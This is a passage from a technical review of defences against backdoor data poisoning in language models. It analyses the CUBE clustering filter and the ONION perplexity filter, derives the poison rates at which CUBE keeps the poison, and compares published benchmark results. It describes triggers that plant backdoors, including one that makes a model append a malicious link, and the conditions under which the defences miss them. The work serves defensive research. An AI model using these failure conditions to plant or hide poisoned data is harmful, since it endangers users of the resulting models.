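CUBE next clusters the compressed vectors with HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise). Berba (2020), in *Understanding Density-based Clustering*, credits the algorithm to Campello, Moulavi and Sander. HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. Unlike simpler methods, it determines the number of clusters from the data and can leave some points unclustered.

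HDBSCAN links every pair of points that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually shrinks that distance. At a large distance, all the points form one group. As the distance shrinks, links disappear and the group breaks into smaller ones. HDBSCAN selects the groups that last longest. It also treats points in sparse regions as further apart than they are, so that a few stray points between two groups do not connect them.

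The minimum cluster size determines whether a split creates new clusters in HDBSCAN. If a cluster splits into two parts that both reach this size, each part becomes a new candidate cluster. If only one part reaches it, that part continues as the original cluster, and the points in the smaller part drop out.

HDBSCAN then chooses between a group and the parts it splits into. It measures how long each one lasts on a scale of 1/distance and adds this up over its members. Suppose the reviews labeled "positive" form one group at a distance of 2, the group splits into clean and poisoned parts at a distance of 1, and both parts dissolve at 0.5. The whole group lasts from 1/2 to 1/1, or 0.5 per review. The parts last from 1/1 to 1/0.5, or 1.0 per review, so HDBSCAN selects the parts, and the poisoned reviews get their own cluster.

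If the split came only at a distance of 0.6, the whole group would last 1.17 per review and the parts 0.33. HDBSCAN would select the whole group, and CUBE would keep the poisoned reviews along with the clean ones. CUBE can therefore separate the two only if the gap between them is wide compared with the spacing of points inside each group.

HDBSCAN labels points that belong to none of the selected clusters as noise. Gao's *Source code for pyod.models.hdbscan* uses HDBSCAN as an outlier detector, giving high scores to noise points and to points with only weak membership in a cluster. These scores would be a poor way to find backdoors, because a poisoned review in the middle of a compact poison cluster is a strong member of that cluster and so gets a low score. CUBE looks for small clusters instead.

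Cui and colleagues do not state a minimum cluster size, although it can determine whether CUBE finds a small amount of poison. With a minimum of 100, for example, the 69 poisoned reviews at a 1% poison rate could never form their own cluster. If they dropped out before the clean cluster had formed, HDBSCAN would classify them as noise. If they dropped out later, they would remain members of the clean cluster and CUBE would keep them. A very low minimum avoids this problem but may split the clean data into many small clusters.

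### Keeping the largest cluster for each label

In the final step, CUBE counts how many examples of each label fall into each cluster. For each label, it keeps the examples in the largest cluster and drops the rest. The paper doesn't mention noise points separately, but "all other samples" includes them. HDBSCAN software usually numbers all noise points −1, as if they were a cluster, so a program that doesn't handle −1 separately could keep the noise whenever it outnumbers every real cluster.

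Suppose that SST-2's 6,920 training reviews are evenly divided, with 3,460 per label, and that an attacker poisons 10% of them at random, with "positive" as the target label. Of the 692 poisoned reviews, 346 were already positive and 346 were negative. The positive label now has 3,114 clean reviews and 692 poisoned ones, and the negative label has 3,114 clean reviews. If the clusters separated clean from poisoned reviews perfectly, CUBE would drop exactly the 692 poisoned reviews.

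Real clusters are less tidy. The following counts are invented, but they show where mistakes come from:

| Label | Group | Clean reviews | Poisoned reviews | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | largest cluster | 2,950 | 12 | keep |
| Positive | second cluster | 0 | 650 | drop |
| Positive | noise | 164 | 30 | drop |
| Negative | largest cluster | 2,900 | 0 | keep |
| Negative | small clusters and noise | 214 | 0 | drop |

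CUBE would flag 1,058 reviews here, 680 of them poisoned. Recall would be 98%, precision 64% and F1 78%. The 12 poisoned reviews that remain would make up 0.2% of the filtered data, probably too few for a working backdoor. Because CUBE applies the same rule to every label, most of the false alarms would come from the negative label, which contains no poison.

CUBE drops every noise point and every smaller cluster, so it can flag examples in a dataset that nobody has poisoned. Flagged examples alone are therefore not evidence of an attack. Removing them can have little effect on accuracy. On unpoisoned SST-2, filtering with CUBE lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

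Some of the clean examples that CUBE removes may be mislabeled and worth removing anyway. If a negative review is labeled "positive" by mistake, the encoder may still place it among the negative reviews. CUBE then removes it because it falls outside the largest positive cluster. However, an encoder that trains for 10 passes may memorize the wrong label and move the review into the positive cluster, where CUBE would keep it.

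### When poison becomes the largest cluster

If poisoned examples outnumber the largest clean cluster under the target label, CUBE keeps them and drops the clean ones. Cui and colleagues assume only that poisoned examples are fewer than normal ones. This assumption doesn't rule out the failure, because an attacker concentrates poisoned examples in the target label, where they can outnumber that cluster even if they are a minority overall.

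The paper does not work out the poison rate at which the rule reverses, but a short calculation gives it. Suppose a dataset has N examples in K classes of equal size, and an attacker poisons a share r of them at random. Each class then keeps N(1 − r)/K clean examples, and all rN poisoned examples carry the target label. If each clean class splits into m equal clusters and the poison forms a single cluster, the poison is largest when:

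rN > N(1 − r)/(Km)

Solving for r gives:

r > 1/(Km + 1)

With two undivided classes, the rule reverses above one third. With four, it reverses above one fifth.

The result changes if the attacker doesn't choose examples at random. Clean-label poisoning uses up clean examples of the target class, which lowers the threshold to 1/(K(m + 1)). Dirty-label poisoning leaves all of them in place and raises it to 1/(Km). The table gives the poison rate above which CUBE would keep the poison:

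| Classes | Clusters per clean class | Clean-label (%) | Mixed-label (%) | Dirty-label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

With two undivided classes, dirty-label poison can never exceed its threshold, because the other class has only half of the dataset to relabel.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE with 10% mixed-label poison, which is well below the threshold if each class forms one cluster. They also tested attacks at rates of up to 20%. At 20%, AG News, which has four classes and 108,000 training texts, would be exactly at the threshold, with 21,600 poisoned texts and 21,600 clean ones under the target label. If each clean class split into three equal clusters, even 10% would be too high for AG News.

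Poisoned examples can more easily outnumber clean ones in a small class. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 messages are spam and an attacker poisons 10% of the dataset at random, with "spam" as the target label. About 45 clean spam messages would remain alongside 100 poisoned ones, so CUBE would keep the poisoned messages even though they make up only a tenth of the data.

If CUBE removes the clean examples of the target label and keeps the poisoned ones, it gives no warning, but a test on trusted clean data should reveal the mistake. All the remaining examples of that label would contain the trigger, so the model could learn to predict the label only when the trigger is present. It would then misclassify most ordinary examples of that class.

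### What CUBE assumes about the data

CUBE's most important assumption is latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters. If they share a cluster, CUBE keeps both, and the filtered dataset may look normal. CUBE also drops nothing if the encoder has learned so little that all examples form one cluster. A small number of flagged examples can therefore mean either that the data is clean or that the clustering failed.

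CUBE also needs the clean examples of each label to form a single cluster. Training helps because it tends to draw examples with the same label closer together. But a label may cover different kinds of text, as "Sports" news does with match reports and stories about contracts. If the clean sports examples formed three equal clusters, CUBE would discard two thirds of them, and less poison would be needed to form the largest cluster, which CUBE keeps. Longer training might prevent the split, but it could also draw the poisoned examples towards the clean ones, because they have the same label.

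The final step requires a fixed set of labels, each with many examples. Without them, CUBE could still cluster the texts but would have no rule for choosing which clusters to keep. Instruction data with free-form answers has no such labels, so users have to adapt the method.

Unlike ONION, CUBE needs no clean reference data. But it has no threshold on individual examples, so a user can't set a target false-alarm rate, such as 5%. Changing the minimum cluster size or the UMAP settings unpredictably affects how many examples CUBE flags.

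Whether CUBE keeps an example depends on the rest of the dataset because CUBE, unlike ONION, has to train on the whole dataset and compare cluster sizes. Suppose a contributor sends 250 clean negative reviews and 250 poisoned reviews labeled "positive". If the user filters this batch alone, the poisoned reviews form the largest positive cluster and CUBE keeps them. If the user first adds the batch to the 6,920 clean SST-2 reviews, about 3,460 clean positive reviews outnumber the poisoned ones, and CUBE drops the poisoned reviews if they form a separate cluster.

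It is therefore safer to combine data from different sources before filtering, provided most of it is clean. When new data arrives, the user has to train the encoder and cluster everything again, which may change some verdicts on the old examples. Verdicts may also change when the user repeats the process on the same data, because training starts from different random values and processes the examples in a different order. OpenBackdoor fixes the random seed for PCA and UMAP in its shared reduction function, but that does not make the encoder's training repeatable. Running CUBE with several seeds would show which verdicts are stable, but each run requires training a new encoder.

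## Both detectors on the same text-classification benchmark

Cui and colleagues, who introduced CUBE, compared it with ONION on the same poisoned training sets. They used SST-2, AG News and HSOL, which has 5,823 short training texts labeled for toxic language. For each dataset and each of four attacks (BadNet, AddSent, SynBkd and StyleBkd), they applied 10% mixed-label poison, ran a defence and trained BERT-base on the result. They also tested BKI, the keyword filter described earlier, and STRIP and RAP, which perturb a text and check how the model's confidence changes. ONION deleted words but kept every example, while CUBE discarded whole examples.

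### Attack success after each defence

The "oracle" row in the benchmark gives results for the perfect filter mentioned earlier. Cui and colleagues had planted the poisoned examples themselves, so they were able to remove exactly those and train BERT on the rest. The figures below are attack success rates (ASR) in percent, and those for HSOL and AG News come from the paper's supplement.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | ONION | CUBE | Oracle |
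|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 100.0 | 29.93 | 15.90 | 12.28 |
| SST-2 | AddSent | 100.0 | 49.78 | 24.01 | 15.35 |
| SST-2 | SynBkd | 86.08 | 89.25 | 45.61 | 32.46 |
| SST-2 | StyleBkd | 77.30 | 83.37 | 22.43 | 29.02 |
| HSOL | BadNet | 99.84 | 43.40 | 100.0 | 7.81 |
| HSOL | AddSent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.99 | 7.97 |
| HSOL | SynBkd | 98.23 | 97.10 | 10.47 | 7.72 |
| HSOL | StyleBkd | 70.39 | 66.86 | 5.92 | 3.78 |
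| AG News | BadNet | 100.0 | 98.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AG News | AddSent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| AG News | SynBkd | 98.05 | 93.37 | 5.72 | 4.96 |
| AG News | StyleBkd | 82.22 | 80.12 | 4.71 | 5.01 |

CUBE left a lower ASR than ONION in 11 of the 12 tests. ONION lowered the ASR by more than five points in only three tests: BadNet on SST-2 and HSOL, and AddSent on SST-2. It barely lowered the ASR of attacks that use sentence structure or style as the trigger, because those triggers contain no stray word to delete.

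The oracle row shows how far a filter could have lowered the ASR. Against BadNet on SST-2, the oracle lowered it by 87.72 points. ONION achieved 80% of that reduction and CUBE 96%. Against AddSent, ONION achieved 59% of the possible reduction and CUBE 90%. CUBE's weakest result on SST-2 was against SynBkd, where it achieved about 75%. The remaining ASR was 13 points above the oracle's, so some poisoned reviews probably stayed in the data.

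However, CUBE's ASR was lower than the oracle's in four tests, by as much as 6.6 points for StyleBkd on SST-2. The oracle already removes all of the poison, so this gap must come from something else, such as chance in training or the clean examples that CUBE also discarded. Differences of a few points between two rows therefore mean little.

On AG News, CUBE nearly matched the oracle for every trigger, so the target class probably did not split into three equal clusters. If it had, the poison would have been the largest cluster.

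CUBE also had little effect on clean accuracy in most tests. On SST-2 and HSOL, it lowered clean accuracy by at most about one point compared with no defence, whereas ONION lowered it by three points on SST-2 with BadNet and five with StyleBkd. CUBE did worse on AG News, where clean accuracy with SynBkd was 87.59% after CUBE and 91.17% after the oracle. The gap was similar with StyleBkd. CUBE probably discarded many clean news texts along with the poison.

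The oracle's clean accuracy on AG News also varied oddly, from about 94% for BadNet and AddSent to only 91% for the two rewriting attacks. A perfect filter should leave much the same clean data whichever trigger the attacker used. Cui and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used a smaller part of AG News for the rewriting attacks, since rewriting 10,800 texts takes far longer than inserting a word into each.

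### The exception on HSOL

With BadNet on HSOL, CUBE left the ASR at 100%, while ONION reduced it to 43.40% and the oracle reduced it to 7.81%. Yet the supplement describes CUBE as "consistently" outperforming every other method on all datasets and triggers. Neither the supplement's text nor the main paper mentions this exception. A longer version of the paper has the same figure for CUBE, so a typesetting error in one table is unlikely, although both versions could contain the same earlier mistake.

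The clean accuracy of 95.13% rules out the possibility that the poisoned examples formed the largest cluster under the target label. If they had, BERT would have misclassified most clean texts of that class, as explained earlier. About half of the HSOL test texts belong to the target class, so clean accuracy would have fallen to around 50%.

If the figure is right, CUBE must have kept many poisoned examples along with the clean ones. Perhaps the encoder placed the two close together, or HDBSCAN merged two groups that were only slightly apart. The BadNet trigger is an unlikely cause, because CUBE handled it well on SST-2, a dataset of similar size, and on AG News. CUBE also handled the other three triggers on HSOL, even though subtler attacks should have been harder to separate.

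Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether CUBE consistently fails on this dataset or failed only in this run. A user would face the same uncertainty with less evidence, because the high clean accuracy would suggest that filtering had worked, and only a test with the attacker's trigger would reveal the backdoor.

Another, much smaller exception occurred on SST-2, where BKI reduced BadNet's ASR to 15.79% and CUBE reduced it to 15.90%. The difference is one test review, so the two methods effectively tied.

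### Two papers, two sets of ONION results

The ONION figures in this benchmark differ widely from those that Qi and colleagues published a year earlier. Both teams attacked BERT-base on SST-2 with rare words and with an inserted sentence, and both ran ONION on training data and on test inputs. The table gives the ASR that remained, in percent:

| Where ONION deleted words | Trigger | Qi and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
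|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | rare word | 13.28 | 29.93 |
| Training data | inserted sentence | 97.03 | 49.78 |
| Test inputs | rare word | 38.05 | 20.50 |
| Test inputs | inserted sentence | 75.60 | 95.50 |

The papers' results also conflict on whether ONION works better on training data or on test inputs. In the original paper, cleaning the training data worked better against rare words and worse against an inserted sentence. In the benchmark, the reverse was true. Qi and colleagues blamed their poor training-data result on leftover words, which evidently did less damage in the benchmark.

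A misunderstanding of the method is unlikely, because Yangyi Chen, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun are authors of both papers. Several differences in setup could matter more:

- **Threshold.** Qi and colleagues tuned a threshold above zero on validation data. The documentation of OpenBackdoor, the toolkit behind the benchmark, gives a default of zero, but the benchmark paper doesn't specify the value used.
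- **Poison rate.** The benchmark used 10%, while the sample data that Qi and colleagues released has 5%.
- **Trigger.** The benchmark's BadNet attack draws on four rare words, and its inserted sentence is "I watch this 3D movie". Qi and colleagues give "I watched this 3D movie" as their example of such a trigger.

A threshold of zero would explain part of the disagreement. ONION would delete more words, so less of the inserted sentence would survive in the training data. It would also catch more rare words at test time and damage more clean texts. The clean-accuracy figures fit this. When Cui and colleagues ran ONION on the test inputs of an unpoisoned SST-2 model, accuracy fell by 4.33 points, compared with 0.88 in the original ONION paper. It fell by 7.42 points on HSOL and 4.98 on AG News.

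But a lower threshold should also have weakened the inserted-sentence attack at test time, where the benchmark's ASR was 20 points higher than the original's. When Qi and colleagues varied only the threshold on SST-2, lower values reduced the ASR of every attack and hardly affected clean accuracy, so the threshold may not explain the benchmark's larger accuracy losses either. A higher poison rate would leave more triggers after cleaning, which could explain why more of the rare-word backdoor survived in the benchmark, but not why less of the sentence backdoor did. Neither paper tests how ONION's results depend on the poison rate or on the wording of the inserted sentence, so the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

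The number of trigger words may also have affected the AG News results. At test time, ONION reduced BadNet's ASR to 10.19% in the benchmark but only to 52.29% in the original paper, where each news text contained five trigger words. The benchmark's illustration of BadNet contains one. If the benchmark's AG News attack also used one, deleting that word would have disabled the trigger.

That success at test time makes ONION's failure on AG News training data more surprising. The ASR after ONION cleaned that data was 98.91%, although Jin and colleagues got 4.96% when they used ONION the same way. The size of the dataset may explain the benchmark result. AG News has 108,000 training texts, so a 10% poison rate means 10,800 poisoned ones. If ONION missed a tenth of those triggers, over 1,000 poisoned texts would remain, each with the target label and a word that rarely occurs elsewhere. The same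 miss rate on SST-2 would leave about 70. Jin and colleagues used a 5% poison rate and more common trigger words, which also appear in clean texts, and this weakens the link between trigger and label.

Results for larger classifiers support only part of the benchmark's findings. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) reports ONION results for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained to classify SST-2 reviews. ONION reduced the ASR from 98.13% to 40.78% for BadNet and from 100% to 85.74% for AddSent, but hardly changed it for the sentence-structure and style attacks. ONION again helped most against rare words, but the figure for the inserted sentence lies between those of the two earlier papers. The comparison omits CUBE for the larger models because retraining them would take too much computation.

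### Gaps in the evidence

Cui and colleagues do not report recall or precision for the training examples that CUBE removed. They publish error rates on test inputs for STRIP and RAP, but not for ONION or CUBE. CUBE could therefore have achieved its near-perfect ASR on AG News while removing many clean examples, and the lower clean accuracy with SynBkd and StyleBkd suggests that it did. The toolkit's CUBE function returns the filtered dataset, so other researchers could compute both measures by comparing it with the original and checking which removed examples were poisoned.

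Cui and colleagues confirm in the checklist at the end of the paper that they reported no error bars. Each defence result appears to come from a single training run. The original ONION experiments had 912 poisoned SST-2 test reviews, and CUBE's 45.61% for SynBkd corresponds to 416 of 912. The ONION, CUBE and oracle figures for BadNet and AddSent also correspond to whole numbers of reviews, after rounding. Averages over several runs would often fall between whole numbers.

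Relying on single runs is less of a concern for the largest differences, such as 100% against 0.58% for AddSent on AG News, than for the 13-point gap between CUBE and the oracle on SST-2 with SynBkd, or for the failure on HSOL.

The 2024 comparison is probably not an independent repetition of the original benchmark. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* lists ASRs of 45.61% and 22.43% for CUBE against SynBkd and StyleBkd on SST-2, the same figures as in the original. Its ONION result for AddSent also matches to two decimal places, as do the ASR and clean accuracy of both STRIP and RAP for that attack. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree this often. However, CUBE's ASR for AddSent is 37.94% in the 2024 paper and 24.01% in the original. If the newer figure came from a new run, CUBE's results vary between runs by more than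 the gap between many pairs of methods.

Cui and colleagues also tested the defences under far fewer conditions than the attacks. They trained undefended models at poison rates from 1% to 20%, with clean-label, dirty-label and mixed-label poison, but tested the defences only at 10% with mixed labels. At 10%, even the smallest dataset gives CUBE several hundred poisoned examples that can form a cluster. At 1%, HSOL would contain only 58. Clean-label poison should also be harder to separate from clean data. The tables therefore don't show how well CUBE works in the cases that should be hardest for it.

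Some of CUBE's advantage may come from its RoBERTa encoder, since BKI used BERT. The benchmark has no results for CUBE with BERT, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from clustering and how much from the stronger model.

Cui and colleagues also designed both CUBE and the benchmark. Their plots of separate poison clusters cover all four attacks, so no trigger in the benchmark was new to them. But the plots all come from SST-2, so the results on HSOL and AG News are a somewhat better test of whether CUBE works on unfamiliar data. Those results include CUBE's closest matches to the oracle and its one complete failure.

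## Both detectors on data for fine-tuning generative models

The benchmark by Cui and colleagues covered classifiers, but many users now fine-tune generative models on datasets of prompts and responses. In the main tests on such data, CUBE removed nearly all the poisoned examples but also discarded many clean ones. ONION left most backdoors working and lowered accuracy.

Most of the evidence comes from two papers that each introduce a rival detector. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes GraCeFul, which clusters the gradients of training examples, meaning the changes each example would make to the model's weights. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each example's gradient separately. The two teams, both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shared two members, so the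 papers are not independent. Both teams also had an interest in showing the weaknesses of older methods.

### From labels to free text

Both teams used four question-answering datasets. A clean example might pair the question "where is electrolux based?" with the answer "Stockholm". In a poisoned version, the attacker adds a trigger to the question and a sentence to the answer, which tells the reader to click a malicious link. The answer itself is still correct. Wu and colleagues give these sizes and average lengths:

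| Dataset | Training examples | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 73 | 5.2 |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 84 | 4.8 |
| NQ | 5,000 | 222 | 5.6 |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 467 | 5.0 |

NQ and CoQA prompts are longer because they include a passage that contains the answer.

This data has no labels, which CUBE uses in its last step. The clean examples also have less in common, because a question about Slovakia's neighbours and one about Charles Dickens, for example, have no shared label to bring them closer together. The clean examples are therefore more likely to form several clusters, which makes CUBE discard more of them.

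The poison, on the other hand, may be easier to find. Every poisoned response in these tests ends with the same sentence, so the poisoned examples share something besides the trigger. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared responses in translation data by the words they contained, those with the same malicious sentence grouped closely and clean ones were scattered.

ONION has more trouble with this format, because long prompts shrink its scores and increase the computation it needs. Wu and colleagues judged that defences relying on small language models were impractical for such long inputs, and they left ONION out of their comparison.

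Deleting words from training prompts also leaves the responses unchanged. If ONION removed the trigger from a poisoned example, the example would pair an ordinary question with an answer that contains the malicious link. Enough of these examples could teach the model to add the link even when the trigger is absent. Discarding the whole example, or cleaning both the prompt and the response, is therefore safer.

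### Adapting the two methods

Wu and colleagues adapted CUBE by first fine-tuning the target model on the poisoned data for one pass. OpenBackdoor's default is 10 passes, but its encoder is much smaller. They then took the model's last hidden state for each example, clustered these vectors, discarded the outliers and trained the model again on the remaining examples.

Neither paper states exactly how CUBE chose which clusters to keep. Without labels, the obvious rule is to treat the whole dataset as one class and keep only its largest cluster. The earlier formula for the poison rate at which CUBE's rule reverses becomes r > 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of equal-sized clean clusters. This threshold is 50% if the clean data forms one cluster and 25% if it forms three. Zhao and colleagues tested poison rates from 1% to 90% and found that CUBE's average F1 was 50% or less when poison made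 up more than half of the data.

Researchers have adapted ONION in several ways, and the results depend heavily on which one they used:

- **Deleting words.** Zhao and colleagues describe ONION as an input-level defence that removes outlier words. They list it among the methods that look for triggers at inference time, so they probably ran it on test questions.
- **Discarding examples with any positive score.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues used this rule on CoQA as well as on translation data.
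- **Discarding examples above a calibrated threshold.** *Cordyceps* (2026) applies this rule to OpenO1-SFT, a dataset of worked reasoning, and uses 500 clean texts to set a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10%.
- **Scoring the output.** *STAR* (2026) uses ONION on the tokens that a reasoning model generates, not on its prompt. This could catch a trigger or odd phrase that the model repeats in its reasoning, but only after the model has started to respond.

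### Attack success and accuracy on Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all four datasets, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. They used the attacks BadNet, AddSent, StyleBkd and CBA, the last of which puts different trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Wu and colleagues also tested CBA, with "consider" and "done" as the triggers, and explain that the backdoor activates only when both are in place.

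Both teams measured accuracy by exact match, so a correct answer in different words counts as wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) also uses exact matching. That match probably covers only the malicious sentence, since the ASR often exceeded 95% even for models that answered fewer than two thirds of ordinary questions correctly.

CUBE reduced the ASR to 0% in all 16 tests, so the table leaves out that column. All figures are percentages.

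| Dataset | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, CUBE | Accuracy, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | BadNet | 84.55 | 5.91 | 39.37 | 38.73 | 25.84 |
| WebQA | AddSent | 49.75 | 1.08 | 41.29 | 38.04 | 26.97 |
| WebQA | CBA | 91.38 | 1.48 | 42.32 | 38.19 | 29.38 |
| WebQA | StyleBkd | 99.02 | 92.62 | 42.72 | 37.80 | 18.16 |
| FreebaseQA | BadNet | 99.45 | 91.10 | 63.25 | 61.20 | 51.30 |
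| FreebaseQA | AddSent | 97.15 | 91.35 | 62.25 | 60.75 | 53.35 |
| FreebaseQA | CBA | 93.95 | 17.55 | 61.95 | 61.80 | 53.95 |
| FreebaseQA | StyleBkd | 99.50 | 99.25 | 63.50 | 61.00 | 52.00 |
| CoQA | BadNet | 98.80 | 96.39 | 73.90 | 70.88 | 63.05 |
| CoQA | AddSent | 98.39 | 96.79 | 73.29 | 74.10 | 61.45 |
| CoQA | CBA | 94.98 | 92.97 | 72.69 | 71.69 | 61.04 |
| CoQA | StyleBkd | 99.00 | 97.79 | 73.69 | 71.69 | 58.84 |
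| NQ | BadNet | 97.75 | 91.95 | 74.55 | 74.55 | 57.25 |
| NQ | AddSent | 99.00 | 83.25 | 75.00 | 74.55 | 59.35 |
| NQ | CBA | 95.85 | 52.95 | 74.50 | 72.80 | 57.60 |
| NQ | StyleBkd | 99.10 | 97.65 | 74.60 | 72.10 | 56.90 |

ONION left the ASR above 80% in 11 of the 16 tests. It did worst on CoQA, the dataset with the longest prompts, where it lowered the ASR by no more than about two points. It stopped all three insertion attacks only on WebQA, which has the shortest prompts. Prompt length doesn't fully explain these results, because ONION failed against BadNet and AddSent on FreebaseQA, whose prompts are only about 10 tokens longer than WebQA's.

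The number of trigger words may also matter. In Wu and colleagues' version of BadNet, all four rare words appear together at the end of the question, as in "tq mn bb cf". Deleting one leaves three odd words, so each deletion improves the perplexity less than it would with a single trigger. CBA's backdoor, by contrast, does not activate if ONION removes even one of its trigger words, which may be why CBA had the lowest ASR after ONION on every dataset except WebQA, where AddSent's was slightly lower.

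ONION lowered accuracy in every test, by 13.9 points on average. Wu and colleagues also tested the same model on the same four datasets before fine-tuning, when it scored 29.33% on WebQA, 54.80% on FreebaseQA, 64.66% on CoQA and 59.55% on NQ. The model fine-tuned with ONION scored lower than the original model in 15 of the 16 tests and about the same in the other.

This is probably because names are often the most surprising words in a factual question. Nobody could answer "where did djokovic come from?" without the word "djokovic". A film review usually has several words that reveal its sentiment, so removing one is less likely to matter.

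ONION gave a very different result when Chen, Zhang and colleagues discarded whole CoQA examples. It flagged all of the rare-word poison and cut the ASR from 98.0% to 0%, but also flagged 58.7% of the clean examples. Accuracy, measured as the share of outputs that contain the reference answer, fell from 65.8% to 61.0%. ONION can therefore find rare words even in data with long prompts.

### How much clean data CUBE discards

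CUBE's ASR of 0% came at the cost of many false alarms. On WebQA with BadNet, its recall was 100% and its F1 was 52.31%. When recall is 100%, precision follows directly from F1:

precision = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.5231 / 1.4769 = 35%

If 100 of 1,000 examples were poisoned, CUBE would flag 100 / 0.354 = 282 examples. It would therefore discard 182 of the 900 clean examples, or about 20%.

The next table gives the shares of clean data for the other tests, in percent, calculated the same way. The last column comes from a separate test in which Zhao and colleagues ran CUBE on unpoisoned data.

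| Dataset | BadNet | AddSent | CBA | StyleBkd | No poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.3 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| CoQA | 44.3 | 21.7 | 48.1 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| NQ | 9.2 | 9.1 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 8.8 |

In 11 of the 16 tests, CUBE discarded a share of clean data within about two percentage points of what it discarded when there was no poison. Most of the false alarms therefore seem to come from how the clean data clusters, not from clean examples that resemble poison. Wu and colleagues' plots support this explanation. On poisoned FreebaseQA, both the clean and the poisoned examples split into two groups some distance apart.

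On FreebaseQA, CUBE would flag about 34% of an unpoisoned dataset and about 40% of one in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The difference is too small for a user to tell whether their dataset was poisoned.

CUBE's recall was 100% in 14 of the 16 tests and at least 98.2% in the other two, both on CoQA. At 98.2%, it missed about 9 of 500 poisoned examples, too few to plant a working backdoor in a model fine-tuned on CoQA.

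Recall was as high for StyleBkd as for rare words, although a writing style should be harder to separate. This suggests that CUBE was detecting the malicious sentence in the responses more than the triggers in the prompts. If the hidden state was taken from the end of each full example, every poisoned vector would come just after the same words. Neither paper reports which token the vector came from or tests responses that vary between poisoned examples, so the perfect recall may not extend to attacks with more varied responses.

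Discarding data lowered accuracy less than the amount discarded might suggest. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CUBE lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average and by 4.9 at most. On CoQA with CBA, it discarded nearly half of the clean examples, and accuracy fell by one point. Llama 2 could answer most CoQA questions before fine-tuning, so it had less to learn, and half of the examples were nearly enough.

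Accuracy would probably fall more on a task that depends more on its training data. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean WebQA raised accuracy by 17 points, the largest gain on any of the four datasets. CUBE lowered accuracy on poisoned WebQA by 8 to 9 points, about half that gain. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller loss on WebQA, between 0.6 and 4.9 points, but their undefended models were also less accurate. They trained only small added modules (LoRA) and report that Wu and colleagues also updated the model's output layer. After CUBE, the two teams' models had similar accuracy, about 38% to 39%.

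The amount of data that CUBE discards can also vary widely under similar conditions. Zhao's and Wu's teams both poisoned 10% of NQ with AddSent and used CUBE to protect Llama 2. Zhao's F1 of 70.97% implies that CUBE discarded 9% of the clean examples, while Wu's F1 of 25.31% implies that it discarded 66%. Accuracy after filtering was 74.55% in Zhao's experiment and 65.10% in Wu's. The trigger sentences and training differed slightly, but a user would hardly expect such changes to determine whether CUBE kept most of the clean data.

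### Vicuna and negative silhouette scores

Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on Vicuna-7B, a chat model of the same size, with BadNet, AddSent and CBA. CUBE again reduced the ASR to 0% in every test. On three datasets it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 5.4 points, but the results on WebQA were much worse:

| Attack on WebQA | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Clean data discarded (%), calculated | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy, CUBE (%) | Silhouette score |
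|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.71 | 24.43 | 69 | 48.08 | 30.81 | −0.0095 |
| AddSent | 100 | 23.65 | 72 | 47.79 | 30.36 | −0.0100 |
| CBA | 100 | 21.39 | 82 | 46.85 | 26.23 | −0.0918 |

With CBA, only about 560 of roughly 3,060 clean examples remained for training.

The silhouette score measures how well a set of clusters fits the data. For each example, a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is:

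s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An example with a = 4 and b = 6 scores 0.33, and one with a = 6 and b = 4 scores −0.33. The average over all examples is between −1 and 1. Values near 1 mean the clusters are compact and far apart, and values near 0 mean they overlap. If the average is negative, examples tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own, so the division doesn't follow a real gap in the data.

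For these tables, Wu and colleagues computed the score from CUBE's verdicts, not from the true labels. The slightly negative values on WebQA mean that the examples CUBE kept and those it flagged were mixed together, not necessarily that the poison was mixed with clean data. One possible cause is that CUBE flagged several separate clusters on different sides of the one it kept. Treating them as a single "poisoned" group would raise a for that group and lower its score, even if each cluster was compact.

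A high silhouette score does not guarantee that CUBE flags the right examples. On Llama 2, its score for WebQA with AddSent was 0.67, the highest of its results, but its precision was only about 34%. The clusters were clearly separated, but CUBE flagged a large share of the clean data as poisoned.

A defender could still use the score, because computing it doesn't require knowing which examples are poisoned. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which introduces another clustering defence, treats values below 0.2 as too low to justify splitting a dataset. It runs two clustering algorithms and keeps all the data if one scores below 0.2 and the other below 0.4. For CUBE on Vicuna, refusing to split WebQA below 0.2 would have saved the clean examples but also kept all of the poison. A low score is better treated as a reason to try another encoder or detector than as evidence that the data is clean.

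### Running time

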